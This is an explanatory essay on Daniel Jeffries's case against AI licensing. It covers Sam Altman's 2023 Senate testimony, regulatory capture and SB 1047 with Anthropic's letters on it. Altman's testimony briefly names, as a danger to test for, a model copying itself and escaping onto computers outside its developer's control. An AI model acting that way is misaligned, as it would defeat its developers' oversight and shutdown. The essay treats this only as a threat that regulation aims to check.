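# Daniel Jeffries on Anthropic, OpenAI and frontier-lab safety lobbying

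## Daniel Jeffries and Sam Altman's 2023 call for licensing

Daniel Jeffries is a technologist, writer and company founder who defends freely downloadable AI models against proposals to require government permission to develop AI. He argues that such proposals, made in the name of safety, would shut out open models and protect the companies already in the lead. Those companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and makes Claude. Both have warned lawmakers that advanced AI could do grave harm, and both earn their money mainly by selling access to models that they keep on their own servers.

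The dispute over licensing became public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license powerful models. Jeffries had already faced a smaller version of the problem at Stability AI, a company known for giving its models away.

### Open weights, licensing and capture

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the examples it learns from. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Jeffries, like most people in this debate, usually calls such models "open source", although many come with conditions of use that strictly open-source software would not have.

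Training Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, took more than 250 high-end processors about a month and cost roughly $600,000, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The finished weights were 4.2 gigabytes, small enough for a home computer. They were expensive to produce but are almost free to copy, and once they are released, the developer can't monitor how people use them or take them back. A company that keeps its weights closed can filter requests, keep logs and cut off customers.

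Licensing, in this dispute, means requiring developers to get a government's permission to train or release certain models, not the copyright licence attached to a downloaded file. Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation by an industry so that it serves the industry and not the public. Entrenchment occurs when a rule makes it harder for newcomers to compete with established companies, whatever the rule's purpose. People often confuse capture with entrenchment, but they need different evidence. A safety test might be well worth its cost and still be one that a firm of a thousand people can afford and a firm of ten cannot. Requiring that test would cause entrenchment even without capture. To establish capture, a critic has to show who shaped the rule and whom it serves.

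### Jeffries's career and interests

Jeffries came to AI through the open-source software business. He worked at Red Hat, which sells support for the Linux operating system, and at Pachyderm, a start-up that made tools for managing machine-learning data. TWIML AI's *Daniel Jeffries*, a profile on a machine-learning podcast's site, also lists work in infrastructure engineering, marketing and "evangelism", which means promoting a technology to developers. He writes a newsletter called Future History. Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries*, a contributor page, lists his piece "Technophobia has a body count", a title that gives a fair idea of his attitude to these questions.

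Jeffries was Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI. An earlier profile, TWIML AI's *Dan Jeffries*, lists him in that post while he was also managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group for companies that make tools for building AI. He later founded and ran Kentauros AI, which develops agents, software that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks. On the TWIML AI podcast episode *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It*, he discussed the firm's upcoming products and how to choose models for them, and stressed the importance of open source.

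Jeffries has a stake in open models because his company, Kentauros AI, builds agents and needs models to run them on. If open models vanished, it would have to rent from the closed labs on their terms. His reputation and the audience for his writing also rest on open software. In his newsletter piece *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he complained of "the proprietary model makers who are telling you open source is bad". The commercial motive he hints at is real, since OpenAI and Anthropic do better when customers cannot get a comparable model for free. Neither their interest nor his opposing one settles whether licensing is a good idea.

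### The delay of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Users soon posted generated photographs of beaten Asian women and made pornography that depicted real people. The program came with a filter against such images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. On 22 September, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, asked the national security adviser and the White House science office to act against releases of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) interpreted her letter as a call to restrict open-source generative models in general. Eshoo named export controls as one option, arguing that the government already used them for technical data with both civilian and dangerous uses. She said that she favoured wide access to AI but objected that Stability AI had carelessly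 released an unsafe model.

The company then held back the next version, 1.5, and Jeffries publicly explained the delay in an October 2022 post, *Why the Future of Open Source AI is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5*. He wrote that regulators and members of the public had pressed the company to do more to stop people using the model illegally or to hurt others, and that many of its own staff shared the concern.

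Stability AI could not hold the model back. Runway, whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 itself on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. The Hugging Face employee julien-c posted the request publicly in the thread *Report: Legal issue(s)*, and closed the thread after Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that the model continued work Runway had helped create, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI later credited version 1.0 to a research team at LMU Munich and version 1.5 to Runway, and said its own exclusive control of development began in late 2022.

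The episode makes it harder to describe Jeffries as an opponent of caution. He had defended a company that delayed a model because of possible misuse, and he later objected to giving the state the power to forbid one. The episode also shows a practical difficulty with licensing. A university group, a start-up and a company with spare processors had all contributed to the same model, and a regulator would have had to decide which of them needed the license.

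### Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023

The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Nobody from Anthropic testified. Altman said in his opening statement that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He grew firmer under questioning, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered. He agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away.

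Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were queen or king for a day. He would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with power to revoke the licence and enforce safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto computers outside their developer's control. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would check whether the model met the stated thresholds. Altman also told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. That is relevant to his personal motive but much less to that of the company, which Marcus had earlier described as largely beholden to Microsoft.

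Such a scheme depends heavily on where the threshold sits, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on it. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a limit that the government could move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. When pushed for examples, he named a model that could help create novel biological agents, and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

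That last example is very broad. Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono a little earlier that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. Yet Marcus had already cited a then-unpublished paper at the hearing on how opinionated language models change their users' views. Read literally, the persuasion test might have covered chatbots already on the market. It would be unfair to treat the phrase as a drafted rule, because Altman was improvising and had first asked to send a considered answer later. But it does show how much the choice of a single criterion could widen or narrow a licensing regime.

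Altman told Ossoff, unprompted, that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects or small-scale researchers, and that less capable models could go ahead under "a different framework". When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Such a burden would entrench the leading companies, which is what critics suspect Altman of wanting. He added that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

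On the record, Altman did not ask Congress to license all AI or to ban open models. But his exemption covered only models below the threshold, and an open project that caught up with the leaders would have crossed it. An agency can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but revoking a licence does nothing to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have good reason to refuse the licence at the start. In practice, Altman's scheme would have left open models alone for as long as they stayed behind the leaders. People who fear that a model could help design a pathogen will think that is right, since a release that can't be undone should be stopped beforehand, while people who doubt the danger will see a limit on competition.

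When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman predicted that there would be many developers but relatively few at the leading edge. He saw dangers in that, but also a benefit, since the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. He also said that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice.

The senators were aware of the risk of capture all along. Marcus supported an agency and wanted a safety review modelled on the one for new drugs, but he warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". He called this regulatory capture, though he was mostly describing entrenchment. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, feared that without money and scientific expertise a new agency would be no match for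 the companies' own scientists. The established companies also disagreed about licensing. IBM's Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. The reluctance of such an old computing company is some evidence against the view that licensing was a plan to protect incumbents. Altman himself had changed his position by May 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he joined other executives that month in urging senators to take a hands-off approach.

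### Stability AI's answer

Three days before the hearing, Stability AI sent the subcommittee its own statement, signed by its chief executive, Emad Mostaque. Jeffries's published biographies list him first as an officer of the company and later as a former officer, but they give no departure date, so they don't establish whether he still worked there. The statement is therefore evidence of Stability AI's position, not of his.

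Stability AI (2023) urged the senators to promote openness "vigorously". It argued that outsiders can inspect an open model for flaws and build safeguards for it, whereas they may have to trust the developer of a closed one. A bank or hospital can adapt an open model on its own machines without handing confidential data to a supplier. Open models also promote competition, because a small firm can build a product on one without paying to train its own. The company pointed to Linux, which runs much of the world's web infrastructure, and warned that "overbroad rules could eliminate" open innovation. Stability AI had an interest in making this case because it sold hosted services built on its models and worked with organisations to adapt them.

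The comparison with Linux is weaker than the company suggested. Inspection helps when someone finds a fault and users install the fix. It does much less to stop a user who wants the harmful output and deliberately removes the safeguard, as people had done with Stable Diffusion's filter.

Mostaque had, however, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for greater caution in developing powerful models, and his company conceded in its statement that larger models might pose a greater risk of misuse or weaponisation. It proposed five areas for action, none of which involved a government licence. Cloud companies might have to report when a customer used their machines for very large training runs. Developers of certain highly capable models might follow security guidelines. Applications would tell users when they were dealing with AI, and those that gave medical, legal or financial advice would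 have to meet performance requirements. Social media platforms would label content with its origin. The government would pay for better tests, public computing power and perhaps a public model.

Altman and Mostaque agreed about the problem more than their businesses would suggest. Both thought the most powerful models needed extra safeguards, and both accepted computing power as a rough way to identify those models. Stability AI wanted the government to be informed about big training runs, while Altman wanted it to be able to block them. The language models Stability AI had just released had three billion and seven billion parameters, against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, so a threshold set at the frontier would probably not have applied to them. But it could have stopped the company from publishing a much stronger model later. In its own statement, the company asked for security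 guidelines for developers of the most capable models, without explaining how a developer could guard such a model and also give the weights away.

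## Jeffries's 2023 case that licensing protects the leading companies

Jeffries argued against licensing in the essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. It was out by 31 October 2023, when Jeremy Malcolm (2023) replied to a forwarded copy on nettime, a mailing list for criticism of the internet. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency five months earlier, but Jeffries mentions neither him nor the hearing. He attacks the policy and mentions OpenAI mostly as an example of a company that learned from releasing its product. Jeffries had also discussed open models on a podcast two weeks after the hearing, and the episode's published description, *E88* (2023), doesn't mention Altman either.

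Jeffries argues that nobody has a sound basis for saying how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and that software becomes safer when many people can inspect and use it. He says licensing would prevent this because newcomers could not get through the process, and that some of the people asking for it own companies that would gain. He accepts some regulation, writing that makers of self-driving cars should face stricter risk assessment because their machines can kill people. But he objects to putting social media algorithms in the same "high risk" class, as he complained the EU's AI Act did. In a later interview, Regulating AI's *A Vision for a Balanced AI Future*, he again favoured separate rules for separate industries.

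### Whom Jeffries accuses

Jeffries accuses the founder of Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, of wanting to outlaw advanced open-source work. He doesn't name him, but presumably means Mustafa Suleyman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Jeffries says the founder owns 22,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors used to train large models. According to Jeffries, this founder and "a few other top AI voices" want licensing so that nobody can compete with them. Jeffries doesn't identify the others, and he quotes no proposal from any of them.

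He also blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He ties it to the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main donors, and says it has joined forces with "AI Doomsday cultists". Yet he thinks most opponents of open models are "not bad people" but "well intentioned extremists", so he accuses only a few of them of commercial self-interest.

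He doesn't keep to this position, and near the end he calls fear of AI "just a con job, designed to fool you", which implies that someone is knowingly deceiving people. A nettime subscriber posting as lynx (2023) answered the essay almost line by line and asked whether Jeffries was assuming another improbable conspiracy. The milder version is easier to defend, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on deliberate deception.

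### Probabilities without a model

Jeffries's main example of a baseless number is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone, which he attributes to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about human extinction from AI. He writes that no formula or statistical model produced the figure, and that anyone who says 20% instead is also reporting a feeling. He contrasts such guesses with the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, which he puts at 1 in 93.

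Jeffries is right that the two numbers differ in kind, because statisticians can count car deaths but have no record of past AI catastrophes to count. A figure that nobody can check is a poor reason to shut down an industry. But if the risk can't be calculated, it is unknown, not necessarily small. Most people would want a new bridge tested before they drove across it, precisely because nobody could yet say how likely it was to fall. Jeffries instead goes from "these numbers are made up" to the conclusion that no disaster is coming, which he has no model to support either.

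His estimates of the benefits have the same weakness. He writes that drivers kill 1.35 million people a year and that AI could prevent about a million of those deaths. Perhaps it could, but he was again guessing about technology that did not yet exist.

Jeffries says free societies let people take risks for themselves. That fits his car comparison, since drivers more or less choose the risk of a journey, but someone who publishes a dangerous model also exposes people who never agreed to it. A society can also learn from car crashes and build safer cars, which it could not do after an extinction.

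Jeffries also dismisses the worried researchers as a small faction. In reply, lynx pointed to the "doomsayers" who worried about carbon dioxide in the 1910s. The example shows that a minority's alarm can be correct, though it is easy to pick in hindsight and many other warnings proved unfounded. Jeffries would therefore have to answer the argument itself, but he declines to, saying that it has no merits to engage with.

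### Open weights and source code

Jeffries bases the software part of his argument on his own career. He started working with Linux in 1998, and at Red Hat he pitched it to system administrators who told him only proprietary systems could be secure. They were wrong, and he thinks critics of open-source AI are repeating their mistake. He also points to cryptography, where the best algorithms are public and mathematicians everywhere can check them for flaws.

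But nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. People write source code for a purpose, so another programmer can follow it and spot an error, but a single weight, one of perhaps billions, usually means nothing by itself. A reader made this point in a comment under Jeffries's essay, comparing a model to a free compiler (a program that translates code) released only in finished form. The reader said people can use such a model for anything but can't rebuild it, because few developers release the training code and data.

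The same reader asked whether Jeffries was defending open weights or true open source, since models such as Meta's Llama have terms that don't qualify as open source. The distinction also matters for the law. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, complained in *Now is the time to define Open Source AI* (2023) that a draft of the EU's AI Act tried to exempt "Open Source AI" when nobody knew what the phrase meant.

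The comparison with Linux still holds in a weaker form. Researchers who have the weights can run whatever tests they like and change parts of the network to see what happens, without the developer's permission. Jeffries credits open models with leading the work on interpretability, the effort to find out how a network produces its answers. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, from 2026, makes a similar point about security researchers and government evaluators.

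Cryptography is a weaker example for Jeffries than it seems. Cryptographers publish the algorithm but keep the key secret, so an attacker who knows the algorithm still can't read the messages. A published model has no secret key, so if the fear is that it could help someone make a weapon, publishing it makes that help available to attackers.

Jeffries's better reply is that closed systems leak. By his account, the American credit agency Equifax lost the personal data of about half the country and is still in business. He expects hackers to get into AI companies too. He adds that an organisation can deserve trust today and lose it when its staff change, which is a good objection to trusting a licensing agency as well as a lab. However, a closed model is still harder to get than an open one, which anyone can download.

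His other evidence is the release of ChatGPT. Users tricked it and mocked its mistakes on social media, and OpenAI used what they posted to improve the model and its safeguards. Jeffries calls these users an unpaid testing team. He also cites a *Fortune* interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said the company had feared that people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, for political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. OpenAI also had not foreseen that people would want the model to write programs.

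ChatGPT's history is good evidence that developers can't predict everything in private, but it is weak support for open weights, because ChatGPT was closed and OpenAI could change it for every user at once. It is also compatible with the kind of licensing Altman described, since a developer can keep learning after a model has passed its tests.

### The cost of a licence

Jeffries says that licensing would "saddle companies with painful bureaucratic processes that take forever", but he doesn't estimate the cost. The concern was common by then. In July, Jeremy Howard had argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that companies such as OpenAI and Google could use new rules to slow down competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply.

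For example, using invented numbers, suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in tests, audits and legal work, whatever the developer's size. Suppose also that the legislature exempts developers with annual budgets below $50 million.

| Developer | Annual budget | Cost as share of budget, no exemption | Cost as share of budget, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
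| Growing | $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| Large | $2 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Without the exemption, the small developer spends a quarter of its budget on compliance, a share 100 times as large as the big company's. The exemption removes that cost, but the growing developer still pays 20 times the big company's share, and a developer that grows from $49 million to $50 million suddenly owes a tenth of its budget. An exemption can therefore protect hobbyists, universities and small start-ups but still burden the firms most likely to challenge the leaders.

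The 5% might not stop such a firm, because training a leading model already costs so much that the licence could be a minor item. Delay could hurt a start-up more than the fee if its investors' money runs out while it waits six months for approval. Developers of open models earn little or nothing from downloads, so they would have to find the fee elsewhere. A legislature could pay small developers' fees, but Jeffries doesn't consider that option.

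### Motive and effect

Jeffries warns of "regulatory capture disguised as safety", a phrase that conflates what a company wants with what a rule does. Economists have a model that separates the two. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that businesses often want the protection regulation can give them. Some airline executives of the time missed the regulated fares that had spared them from competing on price.

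The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they profited when the legal shops had to close. The Baptists were sincere, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the model to AI in 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Jeffries doesn't use it in his essay, though he similarly divides opponents into well-meaning extremists and companies protecting themselves. Yandle himself later applied it to Altman's testimony in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He said Altman's moral appeal "may well be altruistic" but called him a potential bootlegger too, because an established company could help set the standards that everyone else would have to meet. Samuel Crombie and Jack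 Nicastro went further in a piece for Econlib and accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture, which Jeffries's essay does not do.

A financial interest is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, and the law may still save lives. Similarly, powerful open models might be dangerous even if the founder of Inflection AI wanted to keep competitors out. Conversely, a researcher with no shares in any AI company could draft a licensing law out of real fear and leave three companies in control of the market. Proving Jeffries's charge about motive would take evidence such as internal documents, or a company's behaviour when a safety rule threatened its own profits. His claim about the effect of licensing needs figures on costs and on how many firms enter the market. His essay provides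 neither kind of evidence, though the claim about effect is more plausible.

### What policy experts reported in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides some evidence on company strategy. The researchers held 17 interviews that January and February with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which policy goals AI companies were pursuing, then showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

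Under their definition, capture requires that industry influence the policy and that the result go against the public interest. By that standard, a licensing law that served the public would not be capture even if OpenAI had written it. The definition also covers companies that get rules weakened. Most people who complain of capture in AI mean something narrower, which goes back to the economist George Stigler. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts his view that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. In the AI version, the leading companies ask for strict rules that newcomers can't meet.

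Most of the experts worried about the opposite, that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. Only three mentioned the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet built successful businesses from their products, a reason that would stop applying as sales grew. The other thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

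This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that licensing was the industry's main plan. The sample was small and not random, and an expert who didn't mention competition had not necessarily ruled it out. The researchers also cite reports that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. If so, companies that called for licensing might never have seriously lobbied for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats delay as the concern, arguing that technology companies fund much of the research on AI and benefit when governments wait for more of it.

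One former congressional staffer did describe something close to Jeffries's suspicion, saying that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little extra while its competitors have to catch up. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said that companies shape policy through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions politicians discuss. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a company promoting its own practices. In it, Anthropic set itself safety requirements that become stricter as its models grow more capable. They add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial, and most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

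Companies that release open models also lobby. Two of the experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up that publishes the weights of some of its models. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision to exempt the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Another expert described industry attempts to weaken the Act by stretching its exemption for open-source models, the kind of exemption Jeffries wanted governments to grant.

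## SB 1047 in 2024: Jeffries's objections and Anthropic's positions

Jeffries had no particular bill to criticise in 2023. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of very costly AI models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed three sponsors: the youth movement Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks directs. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, so a criticism that was accurate in May could be out of date by the final vote.

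### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The Assembly committee estimated that 10^26 operations was about ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

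Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer chose the protocol's details but had to follow it and publish a copy, with trade secrets and other sensitive parts blacked out.

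Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little supervision. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

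The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop. The main standard was reasonable care, the usual test in negligence law. In applying it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol. The duty of care also covered "derivatives", including copies that other people had modified.

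When Jeffries wrote about the bill, its latest version was from 16 May. The California Legislature revised it on 5 June and several more times over the summer.

| Provision | 16 May | 5 June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size; no cost test | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, but a state agency could change the number of operations from 2027 |
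| When a fine-tuned copy became a new model | Never, however extensive the fine-tuning | Above 25% of the original computation | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Those in the possession of "a person" | Those held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences | Those under the developer's control |

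The May text also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability", roughly the ability to help cause one of the listed catastrophes. Later versions dropped this exemption.

### Jeffries's reading of the May text

Jeffries attacked the bill on X on 26 May, after listening to Hendrycks for several hours. He said its goals were to let only a small group of companies under a special agency create advanced AI, to destroy open-source AI, and to keep model makers liable forever for any misuse of their models.

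The first goal doesn't match the bill's text. The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, issued guidance and charged fees, but developers would not have needed its permission to train or release a model. The Assembly committee rejected the same charge in June, writing that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". But in the same analysis, it proposed that from 2028 developers would need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. That would have been very close to a licence, even with a private auditor issuing it. The final bill kept the yearly audit but did not require developers to pass it before release.

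Jeffries had a stronger case when he called the bill a "de-facto ban on open source AI for advanced models". He accurately quoted the shutdown clause, which covered all copies on computers in the possession of "a person", defined in the bill as any individual or organisation. Read literally, the clause required developers to be able to shut down copies on strangers' computers, which is impossible once the weights are public. He left out the exemption from this requirement, but it would have been hard for a powerful open model to qualify, because the developer had to allow for everything users might later do to it.

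Ten days after his post, the legislature narrowed the clause to the developer's own machines and those of large computing centres. It also excluded models that a developer offers to everyone on the same licence terms, as open-source developers do. The final version covered only models "controlled by a developer". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide that favours the bill, explains that this left out released weights on other people's computers. The amendments had therefore removed the kill switch that Jeffries objected to, except that operators of computing clusters still had to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

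Jeffries also quoted the definition of hazardous capability, which included dangers that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned a model to demonstrate them. He concluded that if someone else made a model dangerous, "the model maker is liable". The clause determined what a developer had to test for but didn't impose liability by itself, and an expert's laboratory demonstration would not have been a catastrophe for which anyone could claim damages. But the developer's protocol also had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable others to produce a hazardous derivative, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Jeffries was therefore right that developers would have to answer for changes other people made to their models.

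The Assembly committee shared some of this concern. It noted that an original developer would have to guarantee that its model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used almost a third as much computation as the initial training, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI said a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one for every 65 million in the original training.

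The committee's amendments removed the phrase "hazardous capability" but kept developers responsible for derivatives of their models. The later $10 million threshold freed small companies from duties when they fine-tuned someone else's model and made big fine-tuners responsible for their own work. It helped the original developer much less, because removing safeguards can be cheap. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative omits copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That looks like a drafting error, since developers still had to test for such changes and both supporters and critics took the bill to cover them.

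Jeffries was wrong to say that liability would extend to "any misuse or crime". Using a model to write fraudulent emails, for example, would not have triggered the bill. He had a better case that liability would last "forever". The final text required yearly statements of compliance for as long as the public could use the model, which could mean indefinitely if its weights were published.

### The allegation against Hendrycks

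Jeffries also accused Hendrycks of lying, calling the claim to protect open-source AI and fine-tuned models an "outright fabrication" and "100% intentional". His evidence was the bill's wording, an infographic, and Hendrycks's belief, as Jeffries reported it, that there was an 80% chance of AI killing everyone. None of this proves that Hendrycks lied. He was hardly hiding his belief if Jeffries could quote it, and someone who fears extinction may sincerely support a bill that does much less than ban open models.

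The bill's campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, promised a council to advocate for "safe and secure open-source AI development". Jeffries objected that an advisory council could not protect anyone, and he had a point, since the council had no power to exempt open models. The final bill replaced it with a slightly stronger provision, one seat for the open-source community on a nine-member board that had to approve regulations. Even if the page oversold the council, that would fall far short of lying about the bill's purpose.

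Other opponents offered more ordinary explanations. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Wiener seemed to intend. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill from the start, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that he wished the bill's supporters were more open about where it was leading, but that he believed them when they called it a bare minimum.

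*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) reported that Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That role is more relevant to regulatory capture than his estimate of extinction risk, though Jeffries didn't mention it in his post. It is still weak evidence of capture, because the bill would also have bound xAI if the company trained a model above the threshold.

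Wiener publicly answered critics by offering to change the bill. Six days before Jeffries's post, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that more than three months remained for amendments and that his staff were available at any time. In August, he said he had already made significant changes for the open-source community (Zeff, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024).

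### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic had proposed. It mainly objected to letting the state sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions. It had spent months on its own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

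Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own safety protocol. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to adopt or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen and a defect in the protocol had contributed, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also wanted the legislature to:

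- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
- remove the references to perjury;
- drop the checks that cloud companies would have to make on large customers;
- narrow the protections for whistleblowers;
- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident;
- delete a rule that required uniform public prices for covered models and large computing clusters.

The legislature granted perhaps half of Anthropic's requests. It removed the division, the perjury provisions and the pricing rule, and it made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to liability. It also adopted a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, although Anthropic had asked for $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The bill kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. Another agency took over some of the division's powers, and the attorney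 general could still ask a court to stop a violation before harm occurred.

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It thought the burden was manageable for "companies like ours" and valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety practices. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. A year later, when it endorsed a different California bill, Anthropic wrote more harshly that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the 2024 effort.

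Safety advocates criticised Anthropic for weakening the bill. Their concern is understandable, because a penalty imposed after mass casualties comes too late to prevent them, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage. The Assembly committee had quoted a think tank's warning against waiting for concrete harms before regulating. Anthropic answered that state officials might prescribe the wrong measures, and that fear of liability would make companies look for better ones.

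### Who would have gained

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. If they had wanted safety rules to keep competitors out, they could have supported it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had argued for federal action without criticising any specific provision. OpenAI could have opposed a state law and still wanted a national licence, but it would have had little reason to fight SB 1047 if it had seen the bill as a way to hold back smaller rivals.

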